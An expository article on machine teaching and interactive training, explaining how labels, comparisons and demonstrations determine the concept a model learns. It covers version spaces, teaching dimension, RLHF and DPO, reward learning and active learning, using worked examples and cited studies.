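# How human guidance in interactive training shapes which concepts a model learns

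## What does it mean for human guidance to pick out a concept?

In interactive training, a person steers a machine learning model as it learns, by labeling examples, choosing between outputs, correcting mistakes, demonstrating a task or giving instructions. This is useful when nobody can write the desired behavior as a program. For example, an email provider's staff can mark messages as spam or not spam even though they cannot list everything that makes a message spam. Similarly, an AI company can pay people to say which of two answers is better when it cannot define a helpful answer in code. The model must learn a rule from these judgments that also covers messages and answers nobody has judged.

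Guidance is everything the person supplies, and a hint is one piece of it. A concept is a rule that sorts cases, as "red" sorts objects and "honest answer" sorts a chatbot's replies. The learned concept is the rule the trained model follows on new cases. It can differ from what the person had in mind even if the person makes no mistakes, because a limited set of hints usually fits more than one rule.

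### A worked example

Take a person who wants to teach "red" to a very simple learner. There are four possible cases, and the learner can end up with any of four rules. Those four rules are its hypothesis space. They sort the cases like this:

| Case | "red" | "square" | "red and square" | "red or square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| red circle | yes | no | no | yes |
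| blue square | no | yes | no | yes |
| blue circle | no | no | no | no |

The person starts by labeling the red square "yes" and the blue circle "no". All four rules give those answers, so the two labels eliminate none of them. The rules that fit every hint so far make up the version space, which is still the whole hypothesis space.

If the person now adds the red circle (yes), that rules out "square" and "red and square", leaving "red" and "red or square". If the person adds the blue square (no) instead, "red" and "red and square" remain. Both labels are needed to leave only "red".

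Even when every label is correct, whether a learner can identify the intended concept depends on which cases are labeled. If the learner needs to find out whether a label depends on color or shape, a hundred red squares and a hundred blue circles won't help, because color and shape always change together in those examples. Labeling just one red circle and one blue square would be enough to tell it which feature matters.

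Teaching is also quicker when the learner has a narrow hypothesis space, meaning that it considers few rules, provided that the target is one of them. Four cases allow sixteen different yes-or-no rules, including odd ones like "everything except blue circles and red squares". The four rules in the table are exactly the ones that fit the first two labels. For a learner open to all sixteen, those two labels would rule out the other twelve, and it would need all four cases labeled before it could settle on "red".

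A single wrong label can ruin this kind of elimination. If the person mistakenly labels the red square "no", all four rules fail. The online AI textbook at artint.info warns that a version space can easily collapse in this way. Mislabeling the red circle is arguably worse. If the person labels it "no" and correctly labels the blue square "no", only "red and square" remains, and no contradiction reveals the mistake.

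If the person stops after the first two labels, the hints don't determine how the learner will sort a red circle. That depends on its inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the hints equally well. The same textbook gives the example of decision trees, which can represent any yes-or-no rule, although the usual methods for building them favor small trees over large ones. In the red-square case, a preference for short rules would favor "red" and "square" over the two compound rules, but would not separate "red" from "square". A learner that also favored rules about color would correctly choose "red", but only partly because of the person's hints.

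### Kinds of hint

Labels are only one kind of hint. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define six, mostly with robots and simulated bodies in mind, but each has a counterpart in the training of a chatbot:

| Hint | What the person supplies | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | a verdict on one case | "7 out of 10" for an answer |
| Comparison | a choice between two cases | "the first answer is better" |
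| Demonstration | an instance of good behavior | an answer the person wrote |
| Correction | an improved version of what the model did | an edited answer |
| Description | a verdict on a property | "answers that name a source are good" |
| Descriptive preference | a choice between two properties | "accuracy matters more than brevity" |

In tests on ten simulated control tasks, the two descriptive kinds generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked better in the one swimming task. A program generated the hints from a score it already knew, so the result shows how much information each kind can carry. The tests did not measure whether people can supply descriptions of that quality.

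The descriptive kinds of guidance are powerful because they can pick out a concept from a single example. If the person labels the red square "yes" and adds "because of its color", "red" is the only candidate left. This is feature feedback, in which the person gives the label and also hints at which property matters. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) points out that the learning algorithm must be equipped to accept such a signal. A learner built to read only yes and no can't use the explanation.

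*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also counts as guidance things people do without meaning to teach, such as pushing a robot away or switching it off. It treats every hint as a choice from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. The learner here is looking for a reward function, which scores behavior instead of sorting it into yes and no, but guidance still works by eliminating candidates. In the paper's example, a robot crossing a room has to learn how the person feels about walking on a rug, dirtying it and reaching the goal. When the person picks one of two routes, that choice cuts the set of possible reward functions in half. If both routes reach the goal, however, the choice doesn't show whether the goal matters. Demonstrating a route eliminates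 more reward functions, because the person implicitly chooses it over every other route, including those that miss the goal.

### Who chooses the cases

Because the choice of cases strongly affects which concept the model learns, it matters who chooses them. The simplest method is to draw cases at random and have a person label them. If the four cases above are equally common, two random draws produce the decisive pair (the red circle and the blue square) only one time in eight, and ten draws produce it about 89% of the time. Real data are seldom so evenly distributed. If red circles make up one case in a hundred, it takes a hundred draws on average to get the first one.

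In active learning, the learner picks the cases and the person only labels them. A learner that tracks its version space would never query the red square, because all its remaining rules classify it the same way. It would first query the red circle, which two rules classify one way and two the other, and then the blue square.

The third arrangement is machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the target chooses training data so that a given learner acquires it. In the toy example the teacher does no better than the active learner, since both need two labels. The teacher's advantage appears in larger hypothesis spaces. Zhu and colleagues estimate that locating a cut-off point on a line to within a thousandth of its length takes on the order of a thousand random examples, about ten chosen by the learner, or two chosen by a teacher who knows where the point is.

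To have this advantage, the teacher must know the learner as well as the target. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line through the origin. Ordinary least squares, which simply fits the data, can learn the line's slope from one point on it. Ridge regression also pulls every estimate toward zero, so it would learn too shallow a slope from that point. If the line rises, the teacher has to give ridge regression a strictly false example, a point slightly above the line, so that the pull brings the estimate back to the true slope.

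In ordinary teaching, too, a true example is not always a good one. *Showing versus Doing* illustrates this with even numbers. The sequences "2, 2, 2" and "2, 18, 202" are both correct samples, and drawing at random with replacement from a finite list would produce either with the same probability, but only the second would give a student much reason to think of even numbers in general.

Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, ran an experiment very similar to the red-square case. Their images varied in size, color, shape and border, and a concept, such as "red" or "red with a border", fixed one to three of these properties. They trained a student network on random examples of each concept, then froze it and trained a second network, the teacher, to pick two examples that would lead the student to guess the concept. For "red", the teacher picked a large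 red square without a border and then a small red circle with a border. The first image fits fourteen of the possible concepts. The second shares only its color with the first, so "red" is the only concept that fits both.

Across concepts, 87% of the teacher's pairs had only the required properties in common, compared with 36% of random pairs. When the researchers trained the two networks together instead, the figure was zero because the networks had developed a private code. OpenAI's account of the work, *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), gives the example that llamas and motorcycles might stand for "dog" in such a code.

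Two positive examples suffice in this setup only because the hypothesis space contains no "or" rules. If it did, no number of red objects labeled "yes" could rule out "red or square". That would take a blue square labeled "no". The teacher's examples help less when the teacher has the wrong picture of the learner, as the study's human students show. Eighty people each saw two examples of each of ten concepts and then sorted new images. Those who got the teacher's examples were right 76% of the time, and those who got random ones 71%. The gain is real but small, and Milli and colleagues suspect that people came with different expectations from the student network's. People tended to give color too much weight.

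### How hints train a language model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. At that stage, it continues a question as readily as it answers one. Human guidance comes afterwards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the four stages of the standard sequence: supervised fine-tuning, collecting preference data, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

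In supervised fine-tuning, human guidance takes the form of demonstrations, which are example responses that the model is trained to imitate. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 of them to train InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Next the model produces several responses to the same prompt, and annotators (the people who label, rank or write training examples) record which they prefer. The screen layout shapes what they record. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields thirty-six, though comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. Other interfaces ask for a graded judgment, from "much better"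 to "much worse", but training often discards the grades and keeps only which response was preferred.

The third stage turns these pairs into a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after a statistical model from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, the probability that an annotator prefers a is the logistic function of the difference:

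$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the annotators' choices.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response's score would change nothing, so the comparisons can't establish how good a response is in absolute terms. Lambert makes the related point that the "chosen" response in the data is only the best of those shown and may still be wrong. When an annotator prefers the less mistaken of two bad answers, that choice is good evidence about which answer is better but poor evidence about what is correct.

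In the last stage, the language model is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the scores only approximate what annotators want. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

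Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is a form of preference optimization, like RLHF, but it skips the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each response by a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred response and the other one. As Lambert explains, this often lowers the probability of both, which may push the policy toward responses that no annotator saw.

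By 2026, these stages were only part of a longer process. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Other AI models now supply much of the preference data in openly published recipes. The leading companies have not made public how they divide the work between people and models.

A comparison can be ambiguous in the same way as the red square. If the preferred response is both more honest and longer, the choice fits "prefer honesty" and "prefer length" equally well. A choice between a long dishonest answer and a short honest one would fit only one of these rules.

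### Why the learned concept shows only in behavior

The toy learner could print its version space at any time, but a neural network has no such list. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the hints. The result is one setting of the weights, with no record of the other rules that would also have fitted. A perfect score on the training examples does not show which rule the network learned, because every rule in the version space would get the same score.

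Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, created this situation on purpose. In their training images, color, shape and size always went together, so a network could get every label right by using any one of them. They then tested the network on images that broke the pattern. If a small blue triangle has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the color of class 3, the network's answer shows which property it was using. Three quite different network designs, each trained ten times from different starting points, all relied mainly on color. Two of them sorted the new images almost perfectly by color and did no better than chance by shape or size. The labels did not favor color, so the preference came from the networks' inductive bias.

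Researchers cannot yet, in general, predict such preferences from a network's design. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) names as an open problem that the field has no precise way to compare designs other than training them and looking at the results. The training data also matter. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites work in which a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learned a shortcut when its training data had little variety and a rule that carried over to new cases when the data had high variety.

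So the evidence about which concept a model has learned comes mostly from its answers to well-chosen new cases. Two questions are enough for the toy learner, because each of the four rules gives a different pair of answers for the red circle and the blue square. A language model could be following any of an enormous number of rules, and many of them will still fit all its answers after a thousand questions.

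## How few examples are needed to teach a concept?

To locate a cut-off on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length, a learner needs about a thousand random examples, ten questions of its own, or two examples chosen by a teacher. To see why, suppose every case is a number between 0 and 1, and the concept is "at least 0.3".

Random examples locate the cut-off slowly because n of them leave gaps of about 1/(n + 1) between neighbors. The cut-off lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and narrowing that gap to 0.001 takes about a thousand examples. A learner that picks its own examples can ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers shrink it by a factor of 1,024. The teacher shows 0.299 labeled "no" and 0.301 labeled "yes", and any cut-off that fits both labels is within 0.001 of the true one.

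To reach an error of one in a billion, the learner would need about a billion random examples or about thirty questions. The teacher would still need only two examples, placed closer together. Zhu (2013) explains in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* that a learner that asks questions still has to explore to find the boundary, while a teacher can guide it there.

### The teaching dimension

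Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave this kind of count a general definition. A teaching set for a concept c is a set of correctly labeled examples that fits c and no other rule in the hypothesis space H. The teaching dimension of c is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of H is the figure for its hardest concept:

$$TD(c, H) = \min\{|T| : c \text{ is the only rule in } H \text{ that fits } T\}$$

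$$TD(H) = \max_{c \in H} TD(c, H)$$

In the red-square example, each of the four rules has a teaching dimension of 2. If the learner considers all sixteen rules, it rises to 4. The teaching dimension can never exceed the number of rules minus one, because a teacher can always pick one example to rule out each rival. An active learner needs at least as many questions as the teaching dimension to be sure of identifying a concept, because those questions and their answers are themselves a teaching set.

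Under this definition, the learner must identify the concept exactly, which is sometimes impossible. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with cut-offs. On the whole numbers from 1 to 10, a teacher can convey "at least 9" with two examples, 8 (no) and 9 (yes). On a continuous line, there is always a gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", so no finite set of examples leaves only one possible cut-off, and the teaching dimension is infinite.

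A version that allows a small error avoids this. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) defines the ε-approximate teaching dimension as the size of the smallest training set that brings the learned classifier f̂ close enough to the target f*:

$$\left| \mathbb{E}[\max(-y f^*(x), 0)] - \mathbb{E}[\max(-y \hat{f}(x), 0)] \right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here y is the correct label of a case x, either +1 or −1. The loss inside each average is zero when the classifier gets the case right and otherwise grows with the case's distance from the boundary. Each average is over cases as they occur in use, and exact teaching corresponds to ε = 0. Two examples are enough to teach the cut-off on a line for any ε above zero, when error is measured as distance from the true value.

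### The shortest lesson for a conjunction

Most concepts involve several features. A conjunction sets a condition on some features and ignores the rest. For example, a spam filter's rule might be "the sender is unknown, there is a link, and the text asks for money". Goldman and Kearns worked out the shortest possible lesson for any rule of this kind. Suppose the learner sees five yes-or-no features of each email, so that attachments and length are irrelevant to the rule. Five emails are then enough:

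| Email | Known sender | Link | Attachment | Long | Asks for money | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no | yes | spam | 32 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | spam | 8 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | not spam | 4 |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | not spam | 2 |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | no | not spam | 1 |

There are initially 243 candidate rules (3 to the power of 5), because a rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature. Email 1 meets all three conditions and is spam, which eliminates every rule that requires the opposite of any of its features and leaves two options per feature. Email 2 has the same relevant features, but the irrelevant ones, attachments and length, are reversed. Since it is also spam, neither of those two features can matter.

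The learner still doesn't know whether the other three features matter. Each remaining email copies email 1 but breaks one condition, and its label, "not spam", proves that the condition is part of the rule.

With n features of which r are relevant, the lesson takes min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. If every feature is relevant, there is nothing to reverse, so the teacher can skip email 2 and the lesson takes n + 1 examples. No shorter lesson works. With only r − 1 negative examples, the learner could pick one broken condition from each and build a rule that fits every example yet lacks at least one true condition. If the learner already knows that rules only ever require features to be *present*, one positive example with all the irrelevant features absent replaces both positive examples, and the total is min(r + 1, n).

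For six features this means at most seven examples. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) compares that with the alternatives. A learner asking its own questions would need between 10 and 64 of them, and the standard formula for random examples gives 96 for a 95% chance of at most 10% error. That figure exceeds the 64 different cases that six features allow because the formula is a conservative guarantee for any distribution of cases. Even so, the teacher needs fewer examples than either alternative, and those examples convey the rule exactly.

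### Why finding the smallest set is hard

For a conjunction, the teacher can choose examples by following a fixed procedure. For an arbitrary list of rules, the teacher has to search for the smallest set of examples that together eliminate every rule except the target. Finding that set was easy in the red-square example because only the red circle and the blue square eliminate any rules.

With thousands of rules and cases, nobody can find the smallest set of examples that teaches the concept by inspection. Goldman and Kearns proved that this problem is equivalent to set cover, the problem of covering a collection of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In practice, a teacher can greedily choose the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals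 at each step. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals.

Some concepts cannot be taught with only a few examples. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that among the rules that people can write as reasonably short formulas using only "and" and "or", the hardest take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that if the hypothesis space is infinite, no general algorithm can decide whether finitely many examples are enough to teach it.

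### A simple class that is expensive to teach

A very simple hypothesis space can have a large teaching dimension. For example, if at most one of a hundred mushrooms is poisonous, the possible rules are "none is poisonous" and, for each mushroom, "only this one is". If one is poisonous, the teacher only has to point to it. If none is, the teacher has to label all hundred "safe", because after ninety-nine labels the last mushroom could still be poisonous. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, analyze this class for n items and show that teaching the "none" rule takes n negative examples, the most that any class of n + 1 rules can require.

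This class is about as simple as a class can be, as measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. It is 1 here because any given mushroom is labeled poisonous by some rule and safe by another, but no rule labels two mushrooms poisonous. When the VC dimension is low, a modest number of random examples is enough to get the error down.

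The two measures give different answers because they define success differently. If no mushroom is poisonous, even the worst rule in the class is wrong about only one mushroom in a hundred. A learner that may be wrong 1% of the time therefore needs no examples, while one that must be exactly right needs a hundred. Whether eliminating that last 1% of error is worth a hundred labels depends on how harmful a mistake would be, and for mushrooms it probably is worth it.

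Teaching a concept can also take fewer examples than the VC dimension of its class. Goldman and Kearns describe classes in which each rule accepts one case that no other rule accepts, along with some combination of other cases. With 1,024 such rules, the VC dimension can be 10, but a teacher can identify any rule with one example, the case that only that rule accepts.

### Learners that share an order of preference

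Labeling a hundred safe mushrooms seems unnecessary if the learner can assume that a helpful teacher would have pointed out any poisonous one they knew of. The classical definition doesn't allow this assumption, because it requires a lesson that works on every learner whose final rule fits the examples, including one that picks arbitrarily among the remaining rules.

Recursive teaching relaxes the requirement. Teacher and learner sort the concepts into layers, starting with the easiest to teach, then the easiest of those that remain, and so on. A lesson only has to separate its concept from others in the same layer or later ones. In the mushroom class, the hundred single-mushroom rules form the first layer, and each needs one example. "None is poisonous" is then the only concept in the second layer, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension, which is the size of the longest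 lesson under the best such layering, is 1 instead of 100.

*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this. Teacher and learner share an order of preference over the rules, and the learner adopts the rule that it prefers to every other rule fitting the examples. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule, under whichever order makes that number smallest. A learner that prefers "none is poisonous" to everything else gives the same result as the layers did. The two dimensions are always equal when the hypothesis space is finite.

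The saving is large for conjunctions. After the first two emails in the table above, eight rules remained, one for each way of including or leaving out the three true conditions. A learner that prefers the rule with the most conditions would already choose the correct one. For this learner, two positive examples are enough to teach any conjunction, however many features there are.

Some infinite classes can be taught with finitely many examples only if the learner prefers some concepts over others. One such class is all intervals that start at 0 and end somewhere below 1. Without a preference, no finite set of examples singles out one interval. If the learner prefers shorter intervals, one positive example at the right-hand end is enough, because every shorter interval excludes that point. Gao and colleagues also show that six examples are enough for any half-space (everything on one side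 of a flat boundary), regardless of the number of dimensions.

The order of preference is an inductive bias that the teacher knows about, so teaching with fewer examples works only as well as the teacher's knowledge is accurate. If the learner actually prefers "only mushroom 1 is poisonous", a teacher who stays silent to convey "none are poisonous" will teach the learner to avoid a safe mushroom.

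Teaching also becomes trivially easy if teacher and learner can number all the concepts and cases and agree that showing case 17 means concept 17. Every lesson would then take one example, without any real teaching. Such an agreement resembles the private code that emerged when Milli and colleagues trained two networks together. The usual safeguard, which Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed in 1996, is that further correct examples must never change the learner's answer once it has found the concept. Preference-based teaching meets this requirement because extra examples only rule out competing concepts.

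Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the scheme that needs the fewest examples while still passing the test, which they call no-clash teaching. When the examples for any two concepts are combined, at most one of those concepts may fit them all. For example, if each concept is a pair of neighboring seats at a table for four, classical and preference-based teaching both need two examples. In no-clash teaching, the teacher names only the first seat of the pair, going clockwise. Seats 1 and 2 both belong to the pair 1–2, but seat 1 doesn't belong to the pair 2–3, so the lessons for those two pairs don't clash. But deciding whether one positive example per concept is enough is NP-hard for no-clash teaching, while it takes only linear time for recursive teaching.

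### Teaching as optimization

So far the learner has kept a list of rules and crossed some out. Most machine learning systems instead fit a single model by minimizing some measure of error. Zhu and colleagues cover both with one formula:

$$\min_{D, \hat{\theta}} \ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat{\theta}) + \eta \, \text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\theta} = \text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

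D is the training set and θ̂ is the model the learner gets from it. The problem has two levels. On the lower level, the learner turns whatever data it receives into a model. On the upper level, the teacher chooses the data, knowing how the learner will use it, and weighs the model's remaining error against the cost of teaching. The number η sets the relative weight of error and cost.

The classical teaching dimension is a special case in which the cost is the number of examples. The risk is zero if the examples rule out every concept except the target, and infinite otherwise.

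Other measures of teaching effort lead to different lessons. Zhu considers a learner, such as a child or a robot with poor sensors, that struggles to tell similar items apart. Two examples right next to the cut-off would be useless to it. If ε is the distance between the examples and the effort of telling them apart is c/ε, the teacher minimizes log(ε) + c/ε plus a constant, and the best distance is exactly c. In another of Zhu's cases, the effort of using examples outweighs the improvement in the learner, so it is best to give none. When the learner is a language model, effort could be measured in tokens instead of examples.

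Since the learner is part of the formula, a teaching set belongs to one learner. The straight line through the origin from the previous section shows by how much the lesson can change. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the teacher gives one example with input 1. Ridge regression chooses the slope θ that minimizes (θx − y)² + λθ², where the last term penalizes steep slopes. For one example the solution is

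$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty λ of 0.5, the true label 2 gives a slope of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. To teach the correct slope of 2, the teacher has to give the label 3, because 3/1.5 = 2. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, would learn a slope of 3 from that example.

A teacher who gives only true labels can get the ridge learner close to a slope of 2. With an input of 10 and the true label 20, it learns a slope of 200/100.5, or about 1.99. A hundred copies of the original true example give the same slope. But no finite number of true examples makes the slope exactly 2.

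Liu and Zhu therefore write the teaching dimension as a function of both the target and the learning algorithm. Their results for boundaries through the origin show that the number of examples also depends on what the teacher wants to convey. One example is enough to teach the boundary to a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to keep its boundary far from the nearest examples. Teaching the exact weights takes λ‖θ*‖² examples, rounded up, where λ is the penalty and ‖θ*‖ is the length of the target's weight vector. With a penalty of 0.5 and a length of 4, that is eight examples.

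### Teaching sets for reward functions

The same ideas apply when a person wants to convey a goal. In the standard setup, a reward function is a weighted sum of features, and the robot knows the features but not the weights. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum that must balance taking a short path against staying away from the furniture. Suppose each meter carries a penalty of a and each bump into the furniture carries a penalty of b. Someone steers the vacuum along a 12-meter path without bumps although a 10-meter path with three bumps was available. If the person chose well, 12a is at most 10a + 3b, so the penalty for a bump is at least two-thirds of the penalty for a meter.

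Every hint of this kind draws a flat boundary through the space of weights and eliminates one side. In general terms, if Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along a path ξ, then preferring ξ⁺ to ξ⁻ implies

$$w \cdot (\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)) \ge 0$$

The weights w that satisfy all such constraints are the version space for rewards. The study of erroneous examples uses these constraints in reverse, to choose demonstrations that let people work out a robot's objective.

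In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked which kinds of hints shrink this space fastest. Of the kinds they compared, five demonstrations left the least ambiguity and five emergency stops left the most. As in the example of the robot and the rug, a demonstration yields many constraints at once, while a comparison yields only one.

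With unlimited hints, the order changes and comparisons do best, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones. Demonstrations show only that the best path beats the others from the same starting point, not how bad the others are.

More hints don't always help, though. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If every possible path through a house crosses the same amount of rug, no choice between paths can reveal how the person feels about rugs, so the teacher needs a second house. This is the same problem as the hundred red squares, except that the environment, rather than the teacher, keeps the features from varying separately.

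Their teaching algorithm treats the task as two set cover problems. It greedily picks environments that together make all the constraints available, then greedily picks hints within them. They tested it in two simulated grid worlds, one with lava to avoid. They generated fifty layouts of each and held ten back. They measured regret, the amount by which the robot's behavior falls short of the best possible under the true reward. On the held-back layouts, regret was zero in the plain grid world and close to zero in the lava world, whichever kind of hint the teacher used. Spreading the same number of hints at random over the layouts left more regret in both worlds.

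Even when hints were random, their location affected how much the model learned. In the lava world, the model learned more from random emergency stops than from random comparisons, because the stops clustered just before the lava, while two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched it.

These results are for an ideal teacher. The algorithm has access to the true reward and the workings of every training environment, and its simulated hints contain no mistakes. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

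### What happens when the assumptions fail

Zhu calls the teacher in this theory "almost omnipotent". The teacher knows the target and how the learner will respond to any data, and the learner can represent the target. Real teaching often falls short of all three conditions, and people might not choose the best examples even if they could.

If the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but not the size of its penalty, no finite training set is sure to teach the exact slope. Zhu and colleagues suggest probing the learner to find the penalty. After giving the example with input 1 and label 3, the teacher can ask the learner to predict the value at input 1. An answer of 2 means the penalty is 0.5, and the teacher can choose the remaining examples accordingly. If the answers are noisy, the teacher needs several of them to estimate the penalty.

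A teacher with a *wrong* idea of the learner does worse, because nothing prompts a correction. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the target slope is 1 and the teacher assumes the learner's penalty is 1. Under the version of the formula used there, the teacher should give input 1 with label 2. But the learner's penalty is 2, so it learns a slope of two-thirds. If the learner knew what the teacher had assumed, it could correct the error by reading the label as 3. When a class contains different learners, even a teacher who understands each of them perfectly can't in general teach them all with one training set, and has to choose between serving the average learner and the worst-off.

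At the far end, the teacher knows nothing about the learner and can only try a training set and look at the result. Large neural networks are arguably close to this, because researchers are poor at predicting their inductive biases. The formula above also treats the training set as a single batch, while networks learn from their examples in sequence.

A target outside the hypothesis space causes a different failure. Suppose the person wants to teach "red or square, but not both" to the learner with four rules. The red circle and the blue square are both correctly labeled "yes", which leaves only "red or square". The learner settles on that rule without any contradiction and will misjudge every red square. If the person does label a red square "no", all four rules fail. A learner that fits a model by minimizing error would end up with some compromise instead. Zhu suggests accepting this and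 aiming for the nearest rule that the learner can represent.

Finally, the teacher may not know the target. Zhu's framework can handle an unsure teacher by replacing the target with a probability distribution over possible targets, but then the lesson conveys the teacher's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

People may more often recognize a concept without being able to state it. Zhu and colleagues mention someone who knows exactly what information to extract from web pages but couldn't write down the rule. Such a person can still pick informative examples but may not be able to find the most efficient ones. On the line from 0 to 1, someone who can judge any single number but doesn't know that the cut-off is 0.3 can't immediately produce the pair 0.299 and 0.301. Finding such a pair by repeated halving takes about ten judgments, as many as the learner would have asked for.

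## What changes when the learner chooses the questions?

Active learning saves the person from searching for good examples, but the learner has to choose its questions before it has learned what the concept looks like.

### How a learner picks its questions

The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, requests a label for the case where the current model's prediction is least certain. If a spam filter gives one email a 97% chance of being spam and another a 52% chance, it requests a label for the second. This takes only one model and little computation, but it relies on the model's confidence being low in the cases where a label would help most.

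A learner that keeps several candidate rules can look for disagreement among them instead. In generalized binary search, it asks about the case that splits the surviving rules most evenly. If every question halves the version space, a thousand rules take ten questions and a million take twenty. For the cut-off on a line, reaching an error of ε therefore takes about

$$n = \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

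questions, or three to four more for every tenfold gain in precision.

The savings over random examples disappear when no question splits the rules evenly. When at most one of the hundred mushrooms is poisonous, each answer of "safe" eliminates only one rule, so the learner may have to ask about all hundred. The savings also shrink when no rule in the hypothesis space fits perfectly. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, cite a lower bound for this case. If the best rule is wrong about a share ν of cases, the number of questions needed to get within ε of its error rate grows at least in proportion to ν²/ε². With ν at 10%, that ratio is 100 for a margin of one percentage point and 10,000 for a tenth of a point.

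A third method weighs the rules by how plausible they are and asks the question with the greatest expected information gain. Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Teaching Versus Active Learning*, use this version:

$$\text{gain}(x) = H(h \mid D) - \sum_y P(y \mid x, D)\, H(h \mid D, x, y)$$

H is the learner's uncertainty about the concept h, D is the set of labels so far, x is the case it might ask about, and y is a possible answer. In the red-square example, four equally plausible rules leave the learner with two bits of uncertainty. Asking about the red circle removes one bit, and asking about the red square removes none.

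When each candidate rule determines the answer, the most informative question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. When people's answers vary, it may not be. Suppose two chatbot responses differ only in trivial wording, and every candidate reward function predicts that annotators will pick each one half the time. Uncertainty sampling ranks this pair first because the answer is as hard to predict as possible, but the expected information gain is zero because neither answer would favor any candidate over another.

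### Searching blind

Halving works on a line with one cut-off because the "yes" cases are known to lie at one end. Suh and colleagues also analyze a concept that is an interval, with "no" on both sides. Until the learner finds a positive case, each "no" only rules out intervals containing that point. The learner can do little better than ask about points on an ever finer grid, starting with 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the remaining eighths. For an interval of width w, this search takes up to about 2/w questions. After the first "yes", two halving searches find the ends in about 2 log₂(2/ε) questions.

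The learner first has to search blindly for a point inside the interval, which takes up to 20 questions if the interval is a tenth of the line wide and up to 2,000 if it is a thousandth wide. Finding the ends then takes about 22 questions at any width, if the permitted error is 0.001. A teacher who knows the interval needs four examples at any width, one just inside and one just outside each end.

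In an experiment by Suh and colleagues, people taught an imaginary robot which car prices they would accept. Prices ran from $500 to $1,500, and the acceptable range was $1,260 to $1,360. A learner using grid search started at $1,000, and its third question was $1,250, just $10 below the range. It got its first "yes" on the fourteenth question and needed twelve more to find both ends of the range. If the person had given one acceptable price at the start, the learner could have skipped the search for one. This is a reason to let both the person and the learner choose examples.

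The search gets much worse with more features. A region that spans a tenth of the range on each of three features fills a thousandth of the space, and with six features it fills a millionth.

A learner may therefore never ask about a rare part of a concept if nothing hints that the part exists. If it is allowed an error of 1%, it can meet that target and stop without having found a region that covers half a percent of cases.

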